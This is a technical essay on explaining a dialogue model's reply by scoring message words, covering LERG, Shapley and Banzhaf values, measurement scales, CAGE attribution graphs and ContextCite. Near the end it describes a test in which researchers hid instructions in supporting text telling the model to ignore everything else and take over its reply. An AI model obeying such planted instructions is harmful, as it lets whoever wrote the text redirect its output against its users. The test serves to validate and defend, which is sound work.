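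Because these scores don't have to add up to the total effect of the message, an analyst can't read them as shares of it, but can still use them to rank words. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) deliberately drops the requirement that scores add up so that it can use other weights. According to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), Banzhaf and Shapley values often rank features similarly in practice, at least for models built from decision trees.

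Limiting the deletions can change the ranking, though, when two words are redundant. Suppose a and b are near-synonyms. Either one raises the log probability by 6, and both together also raise it by 6, while a third word, c, adds 2 in any context. The Shapley values of a, b and c are 3, 3 and 2. If the program can delete only one word at a time, the scores are 0, 0 and 2, because deleting one synonym leaves the other in place. In a longer message, the program can delete both synonyms at once and stay within the limit, so the distortion should be smaller.

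### Consistency and cause identification

The property that Tuan and colleagues call consistency requires Φ_ij to be greater than Φ_ik if putting word i back always moves the probability of reply token j by a greater distance than that of reply token k. Their proof uses the difference between log probabilities as the distance, though this difference can be negative and a distance can't. Suppose that word i always lowers the log probability of token j by 3 and always raises that of token k by 1. The distance is greater for j, so consistency requires j to have the higher score, but LERG_S gives −3 for j and +1 for k.

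With a signed difference the property does hold, because if every difference is larger for j than for k, then so is their average. Any weights will do, as long as they are the same for both tokens. Tuan and colleagues instead cite a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young and conclude that only Shapley's weights have this kind of consistency. But *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) lists the theorem's other premises, and one is that the values add up to the total. That premise already fails when deletions are limited, and without it equal weights qualify too.

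Cause identification compares words of the message. If a reply token is always more probable with word i than with word k, whichever other words are present, then word i should have the higher score. In their proof, Tuan and colleagues again assume weights that fit exactly. For LERG_S a weaker condition is enough, namely that the weight of a subset depends only on its size. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) uses the name semivalues for averages of this kind, which include both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value. Some rearranging gives

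`Φ_ij − Φ_kj = sum over S of [ w(|S|) + w(|S| + 1) ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S with k) ]`

where S runs over the subsets that contain neither word, w is the weight for each size, and f is the log probability of token j. If word i beats word k in every context, the whole sum is positive.

This explains why a, b and c had the same order under every set of weights in the first example. Word a beats b with or without c, and b beats c with or without a. In the example with the synonyms, a beats c when b is absent (6 against 2) but loses when b is present (6 against 8), so the property doesn't apply and the order depends on the weights. In a message of twenty words, one word would have to beat another in all 262,144 contexts for the property to apply. It will often not apply to the pairs an analyst most wants to compare.

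Tuan and colleagues grant that the ordinary Shapley value, calculated from plain probabilities, also has consistency and cause identification. Only the sum rule would set LERG_S apart, and it doesn't hold in their experiments. LERG_S still has a related advantage, because the scores in one row add up to the average change in the log probability of the whole reply when that word is put back, whatever the weights. Changes in the tokens' plain probabilities don't add up to the change in the reply's probability, because the tokens' probabilities multiply.

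### The scale on which to measure certainty

LERG_L uses probabilities and LERG_S uses their logarithms. Another measure of "certainty" is the logit, the raw score that a network gives each token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The choice among these three measures can change which words get credit, even though a single token's probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together.

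Nguyen tested this on the 120 factual questions, with a model called OLMoE-1B-7B. The attribution method was Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in small steps from a blank to the real text and adds up the gradient of the chosen quantity along the way. Nguyen kept the token and everything else fixed and changed only the quantity:

| Quantities compared | Rank correlation of the prompt tokens | Overlap of the top five |
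|---|---|---|
| Logit and log probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The lowest correlation is between the scores based on the token's probability and those based on its logarithm, although these two quantities seem the most alike. At any single point on the path they give the same ranking, because the gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability. But the token's probability changes along the path, and steps where it is high count for more in the sum for the probability than in the sum for the logarithm.

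These correlations come from one model and one method, and LERG doesn't use gradients. Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error. On this model the attributions should add up to a known total, but when Nguyen tested 60 of the questions, they missed it by a median of 47% even with 200 steps.

The choice of scale affects deletion methods too, as the first three-word example shows. Suppose the reply is a single token with a probability of 0.5 given the full message. Its probability is then 0.068 with a and b, and close to zero with any other incomplete set of words. These are the Shapley values as shares of their total on each scale:

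| Word | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | 52.1% | 35.7% |
| b | 39.6% | 35.5% |
| c | 8.3% | 28.8% |

On the probability scale, almost all of the rise comes when the last word is added, and each of the three words is last equally often. On the log scale, a rise from 0.0002 to 0.001 counts for nearly as much as a rise from 0.07 to 0.5, and c contributes little to the early rises. The probability scale better suits someone who cares how often a user would see the reply, but it would be hard to use for a whole reply, whose probability is usually tiny.

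Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found even sharper disagreements in logit and probit models, two simple formulas for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. They calculated Shapley values for the log odds, the probability and the final decision. The results could differ on which feature was most important and even on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. In one case, two features with average values both scored zero on the log-odds scale but above zero on the probability scale. This is partly because they average over a missing feature's possible values, whereas LERG deletes a word. They conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation.

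### Influence that passes through the reply

When scoring each token of the reply, the model receives all the earlier reply tokens, even if words are missing from the message. Each column of LERG's table therefore measures the message's influence on one token, given the tokens before it.

When "The dog is black" is translated as "Le chien est noir", the word "dog" helps decide the form of the last word, because French adjectives agree with their nouns in gender. A dog is "noir" and a house is "noire". But if the program deletes "dog" and scores the same translation, the translation still contains "chien", which is enough for the model to predict a masculine adjective. The probability of "noir" should hardly fall, so "dog" would get almost no credit for it.

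The table as a whole still includes the influence. Deleting "dog" makes "chien" much less likely, and the score appears in the "chien" column. By the chain rule, the row for "dog" still adds up to its full effect on the log probability of the fixed translation. But an analyst can't read a single cell as the whole influence of one word on another. Nguyen writes in a footnote that scores with the earlier tokens held fixed add up to the prompt's contribution given those tokens, which is less than the model's total behaviour at that step.

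The prompt tokens' scores change when earlier reply tokens can also receive credit. Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens with and without this option and found a correlation of 0.63 between the rankings, with an average overlap of 0.56 among the top five. But credit given to "chien" is of little use to someone who wants to know about the message unless it can be traced back to "dog".

Walker and Ewetz call the usual procedure row attribution. An analyst calculates scores for each generated token, discards any credit that goes to earlier generated tokens, and adds up the rest. Their alternative, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), keeps that credit and passes it on. It builds an attribution graph, a network in which each generated token has a link from every earlier token, including prompt tokens. The strength of a link is its attribution score, after negative scores are set to zero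 and the links into each token are rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose that "noir" gets 0.5 of its credit from "black", 0.1 from "dog" and 0.4 from "chien", and that "chien" gets 0.9 from "dog" and 0.1 from "black". Row attribution leaves "dog" with 0.1. CAGE adds the route through "chien", which gives 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.46 for "dog" and 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.54 for "black". For longer texts, the same calculation covers routes with any number of steps. If A is the matrix of link strengths and I is the identity matrix, the total influence is

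`A + A² + A³ + … = A (I − A)^−1`

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems that a model solves in several written steps. They inserted irrelevant sentences into each problem and measured the fraction of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit for the final answer. CAGE did better than row attribution in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method, by 40% on average. One scoring method is close to LERG, since it removes a sentence and measures the drop in the log probability of the generated text. With that method and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the fraction was 0.26 for row attribution and 0.44 for CAGE. CAGE also did better in every test that deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the output fell.

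These tasks favour CAGE, because the answer to an arithmetic problem depends heavily on the steps written before it. Walker and Ewetz point out that CAGE and row attribution are the same for an output of a single token or sentence. A ten-token chat reply is probably between these two cases, with strong links inside phrases such as "thank you" but few chains of reasoning.

CAGE also loses some of what LERG_S measures. Setting negative scores to zero hides any word that makes a token less likely. When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores and skipped the rescaling, the values flipped sign and grew out of control as they passed through the graph. The links into each token always sum to 1, so a token that hardly depends on the preceding text passes on as much credit as one that depends on it completely. As a result, the scores no longer represent changes in certainty.

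## What the experiments found

LERG can only explain a reply whose probability depends on the message. Two years before LERG, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) measured this dependence in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* They trained small dialogue models on ordinary conversations, damaged the history of each test conversation, and recorded how much the perplexity of the human reply rose. This rise is the certainty change on another scale, averaged over a dataset.

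### Damaged histories and older models

The table gives the DailyDialog results for two kinds of network. The transformer is the design behind GPT and nearly all current language models. The LSTM is an older design that processes text one word at a time.

| Change to the history | Transformer | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity of the human reply) | 28.73 | 29.65 |
| Words shuffled within each utterance | +0.15 | +2.82 |
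| Words reversed within each utterance | +0.26 | +3.29 |
| All nouns dropped | +2.60 | +2.22 |
| First utterance dropped | +0.27 | +0.32 |
| Last utterance dropped | +2.43 | +4.84 |

Perplexity is an average per token, which makes changes look small. Sankar and colleagues call most of the changes they measured tiny, and suggest that transformers may treat a history as an unordered bag of words. For a ten-token reply at the transformer's average values, however, shuffling the words in the history lowers the reply's probability by about 5%, and dropping the last utterance lowers it by about 56%. So this model used the last utterance and the nouns, but made little use of word order.

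The transformer had only two layers, because a larger one overfitted the datasets, and it may have been too small to learn much about word order. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) gives another possible reason: language is redundant. A reader who sees "help I you can" can work out the original order, so shuffling destroys little information. LERG's scores are ambiguous in the same way, because a word may get a low score either because the model ignores it or because the rest of the message already implies it.

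In *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation*, Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues (2021) left the dialogue history intact and added a sentence that explained the human reply, such as that finding a buyer for a house makes the speaker happy. They then compared the reply's probability after a valid explanation with its probability after a corrupted one. Some corruptions broke only the logic, by swapping cause and effect or negating the link between them. Others turned the sentence into gibberish by shuffling, reversing or dropping words.

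Broken logic made almost no difference to any model. Gibberish made little difference to several models that use a separate network to read the input. On DailyDialog, gibberish should have made the human reply less probable, but it made it slightly more probable for two of these models. The log probability per reply token rose by 0.02 for BlenderBot and 0.05 for BART-large. For BART-base it rose by much more, 0.38.

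DialoGPT, one of the two models that Tuan and colleagues later fine-tuned, did better. It gave the reply a higher probability after the valid explanation than after gibberish in 71% of cases. The average difference in log probability was 0.15 per token, which makes a ten-token reply about 4.5 times as probable. When the valid explanation was compared with one whose logic was broken, the reply was more probable after the valid one in 57% of cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the average difference was close to zero.

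The models had not been trained on inputs that contain explanations, which could account for some of this. But after Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues fine-tuned BART-base on half of their explanations, it still preferred the logical version only about 60% of the time. This limits what an analyst can learn from a table of word scores. If LERG gives "buyer" a high score for "happy", the model may have learned that the two words tend to occur together without learning which one causes the other.

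A small certainty change can also come from the reply itself. "I don't know" fits almost any conversation, so damaging the history should hardly affect its probability. Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, used this to train dialogue models to give fewer dull replies. Their method, inverse adversarial training, scores each training reply with

`reward = log P_θ(y|x) − log P_θ(y|x′)`

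where x′ is a damaged history. This is exactly the certainty change. The model learns more from replies with a high reward, and a penalty discourages it from giving the same reply when the history is damaged.

On DailyDialog, the human reply's perplexity under damage rose by 2.71 without the training and by 3.69 with it. This is weak evidence, partly because the method trains for this quantity and partly because results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 1.18 and 1.65. Human ratings are more informative. Twenty graduate students chatted with the models and rated them from 1 to 5. With the training, the average rating rose from 2.69 to 3.05 for consistency with the conversation and from 3.05 to 3.34 for diversity, meaning specific rather than dull replies. In a separate comparison, removing the reward lowered diversity from 3.36 to 3.12. The certainty change therefore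 seems to carry some information about how specific a reply is.

A dull reference reply is therefore a poor subject for LERG. Most of the scores will be close to zero, but the method will still rank the words. An analyst should check the certainty change of the whole reply before interpreting the ranking.

### Tests on newer models

These experiments used models that are tiny or outdated by current standards. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports a similar measurement with two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Barenholtz kept a stretch of text fixed, gave the model more and more of the preceding text, and compared the perplexity with intact and with scrambled context. Distant context lowered the perplexity when it was intact but had almost no effect when it was scrambled. The benefit of correct order roughly halved each time the distance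 doubled, and it was still measurable nearly 1,000 tokens back.

The 2019 transformer did the opposite, though the tests also differ in other ways. Barenholtz used books, news and speech in several languages rather than replies in a dialogue. He also scrambled the whole context, whereas Sankar and colleagues kept each word within its own utterance.

Word order matters less in some other tasks. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three models write out their reasoning on competition mathematics problems, shuffled all the words of that reasoning, and made the models answer immediately. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy was 89% before the shuffling and 90% after it. OLMo-3.1-32B stayed at 78%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91% to 62%. Replacing the words with ones drawn at random, according to how often each appeared in the same reasoning, left all three below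 4%. Shuffling did far more damage on programming problems, because it is harder to rebuild a program from jumbled reasoning than to pick out a number, and OLMo fell from 56% to almost zero.

Newer work on conversations mostly supports the 2019 finding that the last utterance matters much more than the first. In *CHARP* (2024), dialogue models trained on only the last few turns did almost as well on full conversations as models trained on all the turns. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on real chats between people and chatbots. Keeping only the latest exchange often left the quality of the next reply unchanged, while deleting the whole history clearly reduced it. About 36% of the users' later messages made sense without any history.

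But Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, and Huang and colleagues had another model judge newly generated replies. Neither measure necessarily changes with the probability of the reference reply. A chatbot with a shortened history can give a different but equally good reply, even if the probability it gives to the recorded human reply falls sharply. None of these studies repeats the 2019 test by scoring human replies with a current chat model.

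The certainty change is still in use, however. *LLM Microscope* (2025) calculates it under the name "contextual log-likelihood gain" to measure how much a retrieved document helps a model answer a question. The paper uses the correct answer as the fixed text, which is easier to justify than fixing one reply in a dialogue, because a factual question usually has one right answer.

### LERG's automatic tests

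Tuan and colleagues tested LERG on GPT and DialoGPT, both fine-tuned on DailyDialog. They compared it with LIME, two versions of the Shapley value, a gradient method, the model's attention weights (which determine how much each token draws on the others) and a random choice of words. Each method that relies on perturbed inputs used 1,000 per message. Repeating the calculations three times hardly changed the results.

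No one knows which words of a message "really" matter to a model, so there is no answer key. Tuan and colleagues instead defined two tests. The necessity test removes the k% of words with the highest scores, which leaves the message x_R. The sufficiency test keeps only those words, which gives x_A. With N for the number of reply tokens, the two measures are

`necessity = exp( (1/N) × [ log P_θ(y|x) − log P_θ(y|x_R) ] )`

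`sufficiency = exp( −(1/N) × log P_θ(y|x_A) )`

Necessity is the factor by which perplexity rises when the top words are removed, so higher is better. If removing them makes a ten-token reply ten times less probable, necessity is 1.26. Sufficiency is the reply's perplexity when the generator is given only the top words, so lower is better.

| Comparison | Gain in necessity | Gain in sufficiency |
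|---|---|---|
| LERG_S over the Shapley value without weights | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| LERG_L over LIME | 2.2% | 3.4% |

Tuan and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for LERG's advantage on these measures. The unweighted Shapley value also did better than LERG_L in the necessity test. The researchers suspect that the regressions behind LERG_L and LIME never reached their best fit. That could also explain why LERG_L beat LIME, since with a perfect fit the two rank the message words identically for each reply token. The other possible source of the difference is the sum of the scores over the whole reply, in which LERG_L gives improbable tokens more weight.

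LERG_S did better than the Shapley value on two other datasets, PersonaChat, in which each speaker plays an assigned character, and XSum, a set of short summaries of news articles. The XSum test used only documents of under 256 tokens with summaries of more than 30 tokens. Treating phrases instead of single tokens as the units gave similar results.

Some individual explanations look sensible. In one, LERG links "hot potato" in the reply to a phrase about reducing the price of gasoline. In another, it links "carry" to bags and suitcases but doesn't identify "carry-on luggage" as a unit. Tuan and colleagues point out that such an error could come from either the explanation or the model, and their tests can't determine which.

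### Scoring a method on its own quantity

Both automatic tests are partly circular. The necessity measure takes the certainty change, which is a change in the reply's log probability, divides it by the reply's length and exponentiates the result. LERG_S scores each word by its average effect on the same log probability, whereas the Shapley value in the comparison uses plain probabilities. LERG_S therefore has an advantage in a test that also uses the log scale, and the 12.8% may reflect little more than that advantage.

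The tests still have some value because they remove several words together, while each score comes from adding one word at a time. In the earlier example with two near-synonyms, deleting one word at a time ranked the third word first. Removing that word and one synonym lowers the log probability by only 2, whereas removing both synonyms, which the Shapley value ranks first, lowers it by 6. The Shapley value would therefore correctly do better on the necessity test.

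But a program could get a top score on the test without any theory of attribution. A message of 20 words has only 4,845 groups of four words, so the program could remove each group in turn and pick the one whose removal lowers the probability of the human reply the most. No ranking could beat it on the necessity measure at that size. So a high score means a method is good at finding words that affect this probability. The test doesn't measure whether the probability is the right thing to explain.

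The perplexity of the human reply also sometimes fell below its value for the full message when the model saw only the words that LERG_S selected. Tuan and colleagues conclude that LERG_S finds the relevant words and avoids those that make the model less certain. However, the method uses the human reply to choose the words, keeping those that favour this reply and dropping those that favour others. Suppose the message is "Shall we have pizza or sushi tonight?" and the human reply is about pizza. Dropping "sushi" could well make that reply more probable, but the shorter message would be a worse record of what was asked, and the model would seem more certain only because the method had removed the alternative.

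The comparison with random words controls for the length of the input. Barenholtz found that perplexity tends to fall as a context gets longer, even if the text consists of random tokens. Removing words from a message could therefore raise the perplexity of the reply just by shortening the input. Removing the same number of random words shows how large this effect is, and removing the selected words has to raise the perplexity more than that.

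### The user study

In their last test, Tuan and colleagues showed crowd workers the top 20% of the words in a message and asked them to pick the reply from four candidates. One was the human reply, two came from other dialogues, and one came from elsewhere in the same dialogue. The workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The study covered 200 conversations with messages of at least ten tokens. Three workers answered for each conversation and method, giving 600 answers per method.

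| Words chosen by | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LERG_S | 56.03% | 3.35 |
| Shapley value without weights | 53.65% | 3.20 |
| LERG_L | 47.97% | 3.24 |
| LIME | 46.37% | 3.26 |
| Gradient | 42.52% | 2.97 |
| Random choice | 36.15% | 3.00 |
| Attention | 34.75% | 2.81 |

LERG_S scored 56%, about 20 points above the 36% for random words from the message, and that gap is far too large to be due to chance. Tuan and colleagues compare the 56% with the 25% expected from guessing, but 36% is the fairer baseline because even random words give some hint of the message's topic.

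Its lead over the unweighted Shapley value is only 2.4 points. If the 600 answers for each method are independent, the margin of error on that lead is about 5.6 points either way. Tuan and colleagues call the lead significant, but they report significance tests only for the automatic measures. The abstract gives LERG's improvement as 4.4% to 12.8%. The lower figure is this lead in relative terms (56.03 is 4.4% more than 53.65). LERG_L's gains over LIME are all smaller than that.

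Because of the study's design, knowing the topic of a message also helps a lot. A worker who can tell only what the conversation is about can usually rule out the two candidates from other dialogues, and guessing between the remaining two would be right 50% of the time. Workers don't always recognise the topic from a fifth of the words, so their average of 56% probably means that they sometimes learned more than the topic, but the study can't separate the effect of the topic from that of anything else they learned.

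A larger problem is that the study counts the human reply as the right answer. Suppose a message reads "My flight leaves at six and I can't find my passport", and the human reply is "Have you looked in your suitcase?" The words "find" and "passport" would help almost anyone choose that reply, and they would help just as much if the model always produced "Have a nice trip!" A person who picked good keywords without seeing the model could score well. The study therefore measures whether the selected words are informative to people. A test of whether people understand the model would have them predict its reply, or how that reply changes when a word in the message changes.

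### Deleting words and averaging over replacements

Deleting words can also make the input unnatural, which weakens both LERG's scores and its tests. Removing "are" from "How are you today?" leaves "How you today?", which is unlike most of the ordinary text a model is trained on. The probability of the reply may then fall because "are" carried information or because the input is now odd. Tuan and colleagues tried to limit the oddness by changing at most half the words when computing the scores. But when the sufficiency test keeps less than half of a message, its inputs are more fragmentary than any used for the scores.

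One remedy is to train a separate model on each kind of altered text, as *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) did. Shuffled contexts aren't unusual input for a model trained on them. That model's performance shows how much useful information the shuffled text contains, but not how an existing model uses it, so this method can't replace LERG.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* keeps the existing model and replaces deletion with averaging. To score the token at position i, the method puts every other token of the vocabulary in its place as well, scores the same reply each time, and weights each result by how well the replacement fits the rest of the prompt. With r for the fixed reply, the score is

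`A_i = log P(r|x) − log [ sum over v of B_i(v) × P(r | x with v at position i) ]`

B_i(v) is the probability that token v stands at position i, given all the other tokens of the prompt. A language model only predicts forwards, so it doesn't supply this number directly. The researchers get it from Bayes' rule, by multiplying two things that the model can compute and rescaling the products to sum to 1:

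`B_i(v) ∝ P(v | tokens before i) × P(tokens after i | tokens before i, then v)`

In an invented example, the reply "Fine thank you" has a probability of 0.04 after "How are you today?" and 0.008 after "How you today?" Deletion gives "are" a score of log(0.04 / 0.008), or 1.61. Now suppose that only three words fit the gap:

| Word in the gap | Weight B | Probability of the reply | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
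| are | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.0360 |
| were | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| is | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Average | | | 0.0378 |

The score is log(0.04 / 0.0378), or about 0.06. Without the word, the probability of the reference reply is barely lower, because the rest of the sentence makes the word easy to predict.

The formula also caps each token's score at −log B_i, because the average always includes the original token. A token that the context makes 90% certain can't score above 0.11, however strongly the reply depends on it. Two words that imply each other will both score low. LERG_S handles this redundancy better because some of its perturbed inputs lack both words. Averaging is better for measuring what a token adds to an otherwise complete prompt.

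The researchers applied the method to eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and to seven prompts, using the models' own replies. They also measured the uncertainty at each prompt position as the entropy of B. Scores near zero mostly occurred where the entropy was low. This is partly because the upper limit prevents predictable tokens from having high positive scores. However, in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two older models, many tokens were hard to predict and also had no effect on the reply. The researchers take this as a sign of incomplete training.

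A negative score means the reply would be more probable with other plausible tokens in that position. In one prompt, a text about the Cassini space probe followed the label "Passage", which the model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct splits into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score, and the model's jumbled reply repeated the answer to the question and then described a sentence. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model began with "The answer is 1997". Even the nonsense word "Passentence" produced the same improvement.

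The researchers also compared their scores with those of five other methods, including LIME and deletion of single tokens, on six of the models. In most cases their method did better or nearly as well. But these comparisons, like LERG's, re-score a fixed reply, so they are circular in the same way. The method also takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt requires scoring the reply a million times. The researchers suggest using only the most probable replacements, which would reduce the computation.

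They ran one test that avoids the circularity. For each prompt token, they took the most probable replacements, had the model generate a new reply for each, and counted how often the original reply came back word for word. It came back less often when the replaced token had a high score. So for these small models, a score calculated from one fixed reply gave some indication whether the model's actual output would change. Counting exact matches treats any rewording as a different reply, but the evidence is still more direct than any that Tuan and colleagues offer for LERG. The test works because the fixed reply was one that the model tended to give. For a human reply with a probability of one in 83 billion, the count would be zero with or without a replacement.

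## The human reply and the model's own reply

Scoring a fixed reply can show which words in a message make a particular human reply likely, or which words led the model to the reply it gave. The calculation is the same in both cases except for the reply being scored.

Suppose a user writes, "My sister broke her leg skiing, so I'm cooking for her this week." The human reply in the dataset is "Was she on a black run?" The model replies "What are you going to make?" and would practically never ask about the slope. These are invented log probabilities for the two replies:

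| Message | Human reply | Model's own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −24.0 | −3.0 |
| Without "skiing" | −31.0 | −3.1 |
| Without "cooking" | −24.3 | −8.0 |

For the human reply, the certainty change is 7.0 for "skiing" and 0.3 for "cooking". For the model's own reply, it is 0.1 for "skiing" and 5.0 for "cooking". Deleting "skiing" makes the human reply about 1,100 times less likely, so an analyst who scores only that reply will report that "skiing" is the important word. But no user would notice this change, because the human reply had a probability of one in 26 billion before the deletion. Users see the model's own reply, and deleting "skiing" lowers its probability only from 5.0% to 4.5%, while deleting "cooking" lowers it to 0.03%.

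Both sets of scores are correct but, as Nguyen argues, neither means anything until the analyst states which question it answers. LERG answers the first question, but someone who wants to know why a chatbot asked about food needs an answer to the second.

### How far apart the two replies are

The choice of reference reply would matter less if models replied much as people do. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. They used five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and chats between people and chatbots. Each model continued a conversation in place of a human speaker, and the researchers calculated its perplexity on its own text and on what the person had written. Base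 models had about the same perplexity on both. Instruction-tuned models had very low perplexity on their own text and much higher perplexity on the human text.

The models in this test wrote the user's turns, a role that instruction tuning doesn't prepare them for, so the gap may be smaller when they write as assistants. Still, most chatbots people use are instruction-tuned, and for them a human reply seems to be a poor substitute for the model's own reply. The models that Tuan and colleagues used are probably closer to base models, because they were trained only to predict human text.

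Two replies with equal perplexity can still have different explanations. A base model might assign the same probability to the question about the slope and the question about food, but the two probabilities would depend on different words.

Scoring a human reply also changes the text that the model reads at each step. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) gave a translation model the beginning of either a human translation or its own. They divided the credit for the model's top choice of next token between the source sentence and the translation so far. When the model was continuing its own translation, it relied more on the source sentence and concentrated on fewer source words. They suggest this is because the model's translations are simpler than human ones, with fewer rare words and less reordering.

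If dialogue models behave the same way, scores for a human reply will tend to understate how much a model uses the message when it writes its own reply. But the experiment used one small English–French translation model, and translation depends on its input much more closely than conversation does.

### A direct comparison on stories

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, calculated attributions for a human sentence and for the model's own sentence in the same contexts. Their model is a 355-million-parameter diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. It had to supply the missing third sentence in each of 1,000 five-sentence stories. They applied a version of Integrated Gradients at successive steps as the model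 filled in the blanks.

They wanted to know whether the model writes better sentences when it relies more on the surrounding text. They measured reliance as the total size of the attributions to the other four sentences, and quality as the word overlap between the model's sentence and the human one.

| | Human sentence as target | Model's own sentence as target |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reliance with quality, all steps together | 0.197 | 0.013 |
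| Correlation at individual steps | 0.19 to 0.24 throughout | near zero at first, rising late |
| Average ratio of attribution after the gap to attribution before it | 1.12 | 0.97 |

An analyst who used the human sentence as the target would conclude that relying on context goes with better writing from the first step on, but with the model's own sentence as the target, this relation appears only late in the process. Neither correlation is strong, since 0.197 corresponds to about 4% of the variation in quality.

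For both targets, the attributions were largest next to the gap and faded with distance, although the human sentence shifted the balance slightly towards the text after the gap.

Aswal and Hudelot offer a hypothesis for the difference in the correlations, but they didn't test it. When the model's sentence shares many words with the human one, the human sentence is close to what the model is producing anyway. It may get larger gradients for that reason alone, however much the model relied on the context. The human sentence is both the target of the attributions and the standard of quality, so the two measurements can rise together. One test would be to have people rate the model's sentences without seeing the human version, and check whether the correlation disappears.

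This is a single small model of an unusual kind, and Aswal and Hudelot treat the method's results as hypotheses that direct interventions must confirm. The method measures sensitivity to small changes, whereas LERG deletes words, so the size of the effect may not carry over to LERG. But anyone who uses LERG's scores to study whether models that use the message more give better replies should expect the same problem.

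### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use almost the same measurement as LERG to answer the second question. Their method, also called ContextCite, explains a reply that the model has just generated from a question and some supporting text, such as a Wikipedia article. It divides the supporting text into sources, usually sentences, and proceeds as follows:

1. It removes a random selection of sources, keeping each with a probability of one half.
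2. It scores the model's original reply given what is left.
3. It repeats this, often only 32 times, and fits a linear model that predicts the reply's probability from which sources are present.

Write v_i = 1 if source i is present and 0 if it isn't, and f(v) for the probability of the original reply. The fit is then

`choose b, w_1, …, w_d to minimise the average over v of [ g(v) − (b + w_1 v_1 + … + w_d v_d) ]² + λ × ( |w_1| + … + |w_d| )`

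`where g(v) = log[ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ]`

The weight w_i is the attribution of source i. The last term penalises large weights, so most end up at exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this by observing that only a few sources usually matter. They count a source as relevant if removing it changes the reply's probability by at least a factor of two, and found few such sources even in long texts. In one example, the penalty lets them fit 98 weights from 32 measurements.

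The function g is the log odds of the whole reply. For an improbable reply, the log odds are almost equal to the log probability (−6.907 against −6.908 at a probability of 0.001), so choosing one over the other would make practically no difference for most human replies in dialogue. But a model can give its own sentence a probability close to 1. If removing a source lowers that probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the log probability falls by only 0.009, while the log odds fall by 2.3.

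ContextCite is also mathematically close to LERG_S. If ContextCite tried every combination of sources and dropped the penalty, each source's weight would be its Banzhaf value, which is the average change in log odds from adding that source, with all combinations counting equally. For an improbable reply, LERG_S with equal weights and no limit on deletions would give nearly the same number for the reply as a whole. The main difference is therefore that LERG_S scores a human reply, while ContextCite scores the model's own.

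Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores with two metrics. The first is the fall in the reply's log probability when the program removes the k highest-scoring sources, which is LERG's necessity measure without the division by length. The second, the linear datamodeling score, uses new random removals. After each one, the program adds up the scores of the remaining sources, and the metric is the rank correlation between these sums and the reply's actual probabilities. This test is stricter because a method must also score the unimportant sources correctly.

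The experiments used two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one source at a time. Attention performed almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini.

Both metrics re-score the original reply, so they are circular in the same way as LERG's tests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran tests that avoid this circularity. In one, they kept only the highest-scoring sources and had Llama-3-8B answer the question again, and its answers improved on both datasets. In another, they hid instructions in the text to take over the model's reply, such as an order to ignore everything else. Because they had planted these instructions, they knew in advance which source should score highest,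 and ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time. LERG could at most have shown that the instruction made a human reply less likely, without connecting the instruction to what the model wrote.

Another run of the model might produce a different reply, and so a different explanation. This matters more for claims about how a model generally responds to a message than for explaining the one reply a user received. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* explains the model's most frequent reply, which helps when replies are short, but long replies would rarely repeat.

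### What a low score means

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it, and they designed ContextCite to find the causes. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, the sentence caused the statement without supporting it.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) show in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that the opposite case also occurs. A passage can fully support the reply and still score near zero, because the model learned the same fact in training and would have given the reply anyway. Trinh et al. compared rankings of passages before and after fine-tuning models on knowledge the passages contained. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, ContextCite scored 0.42 for Llama 3 8B, and three other methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43.

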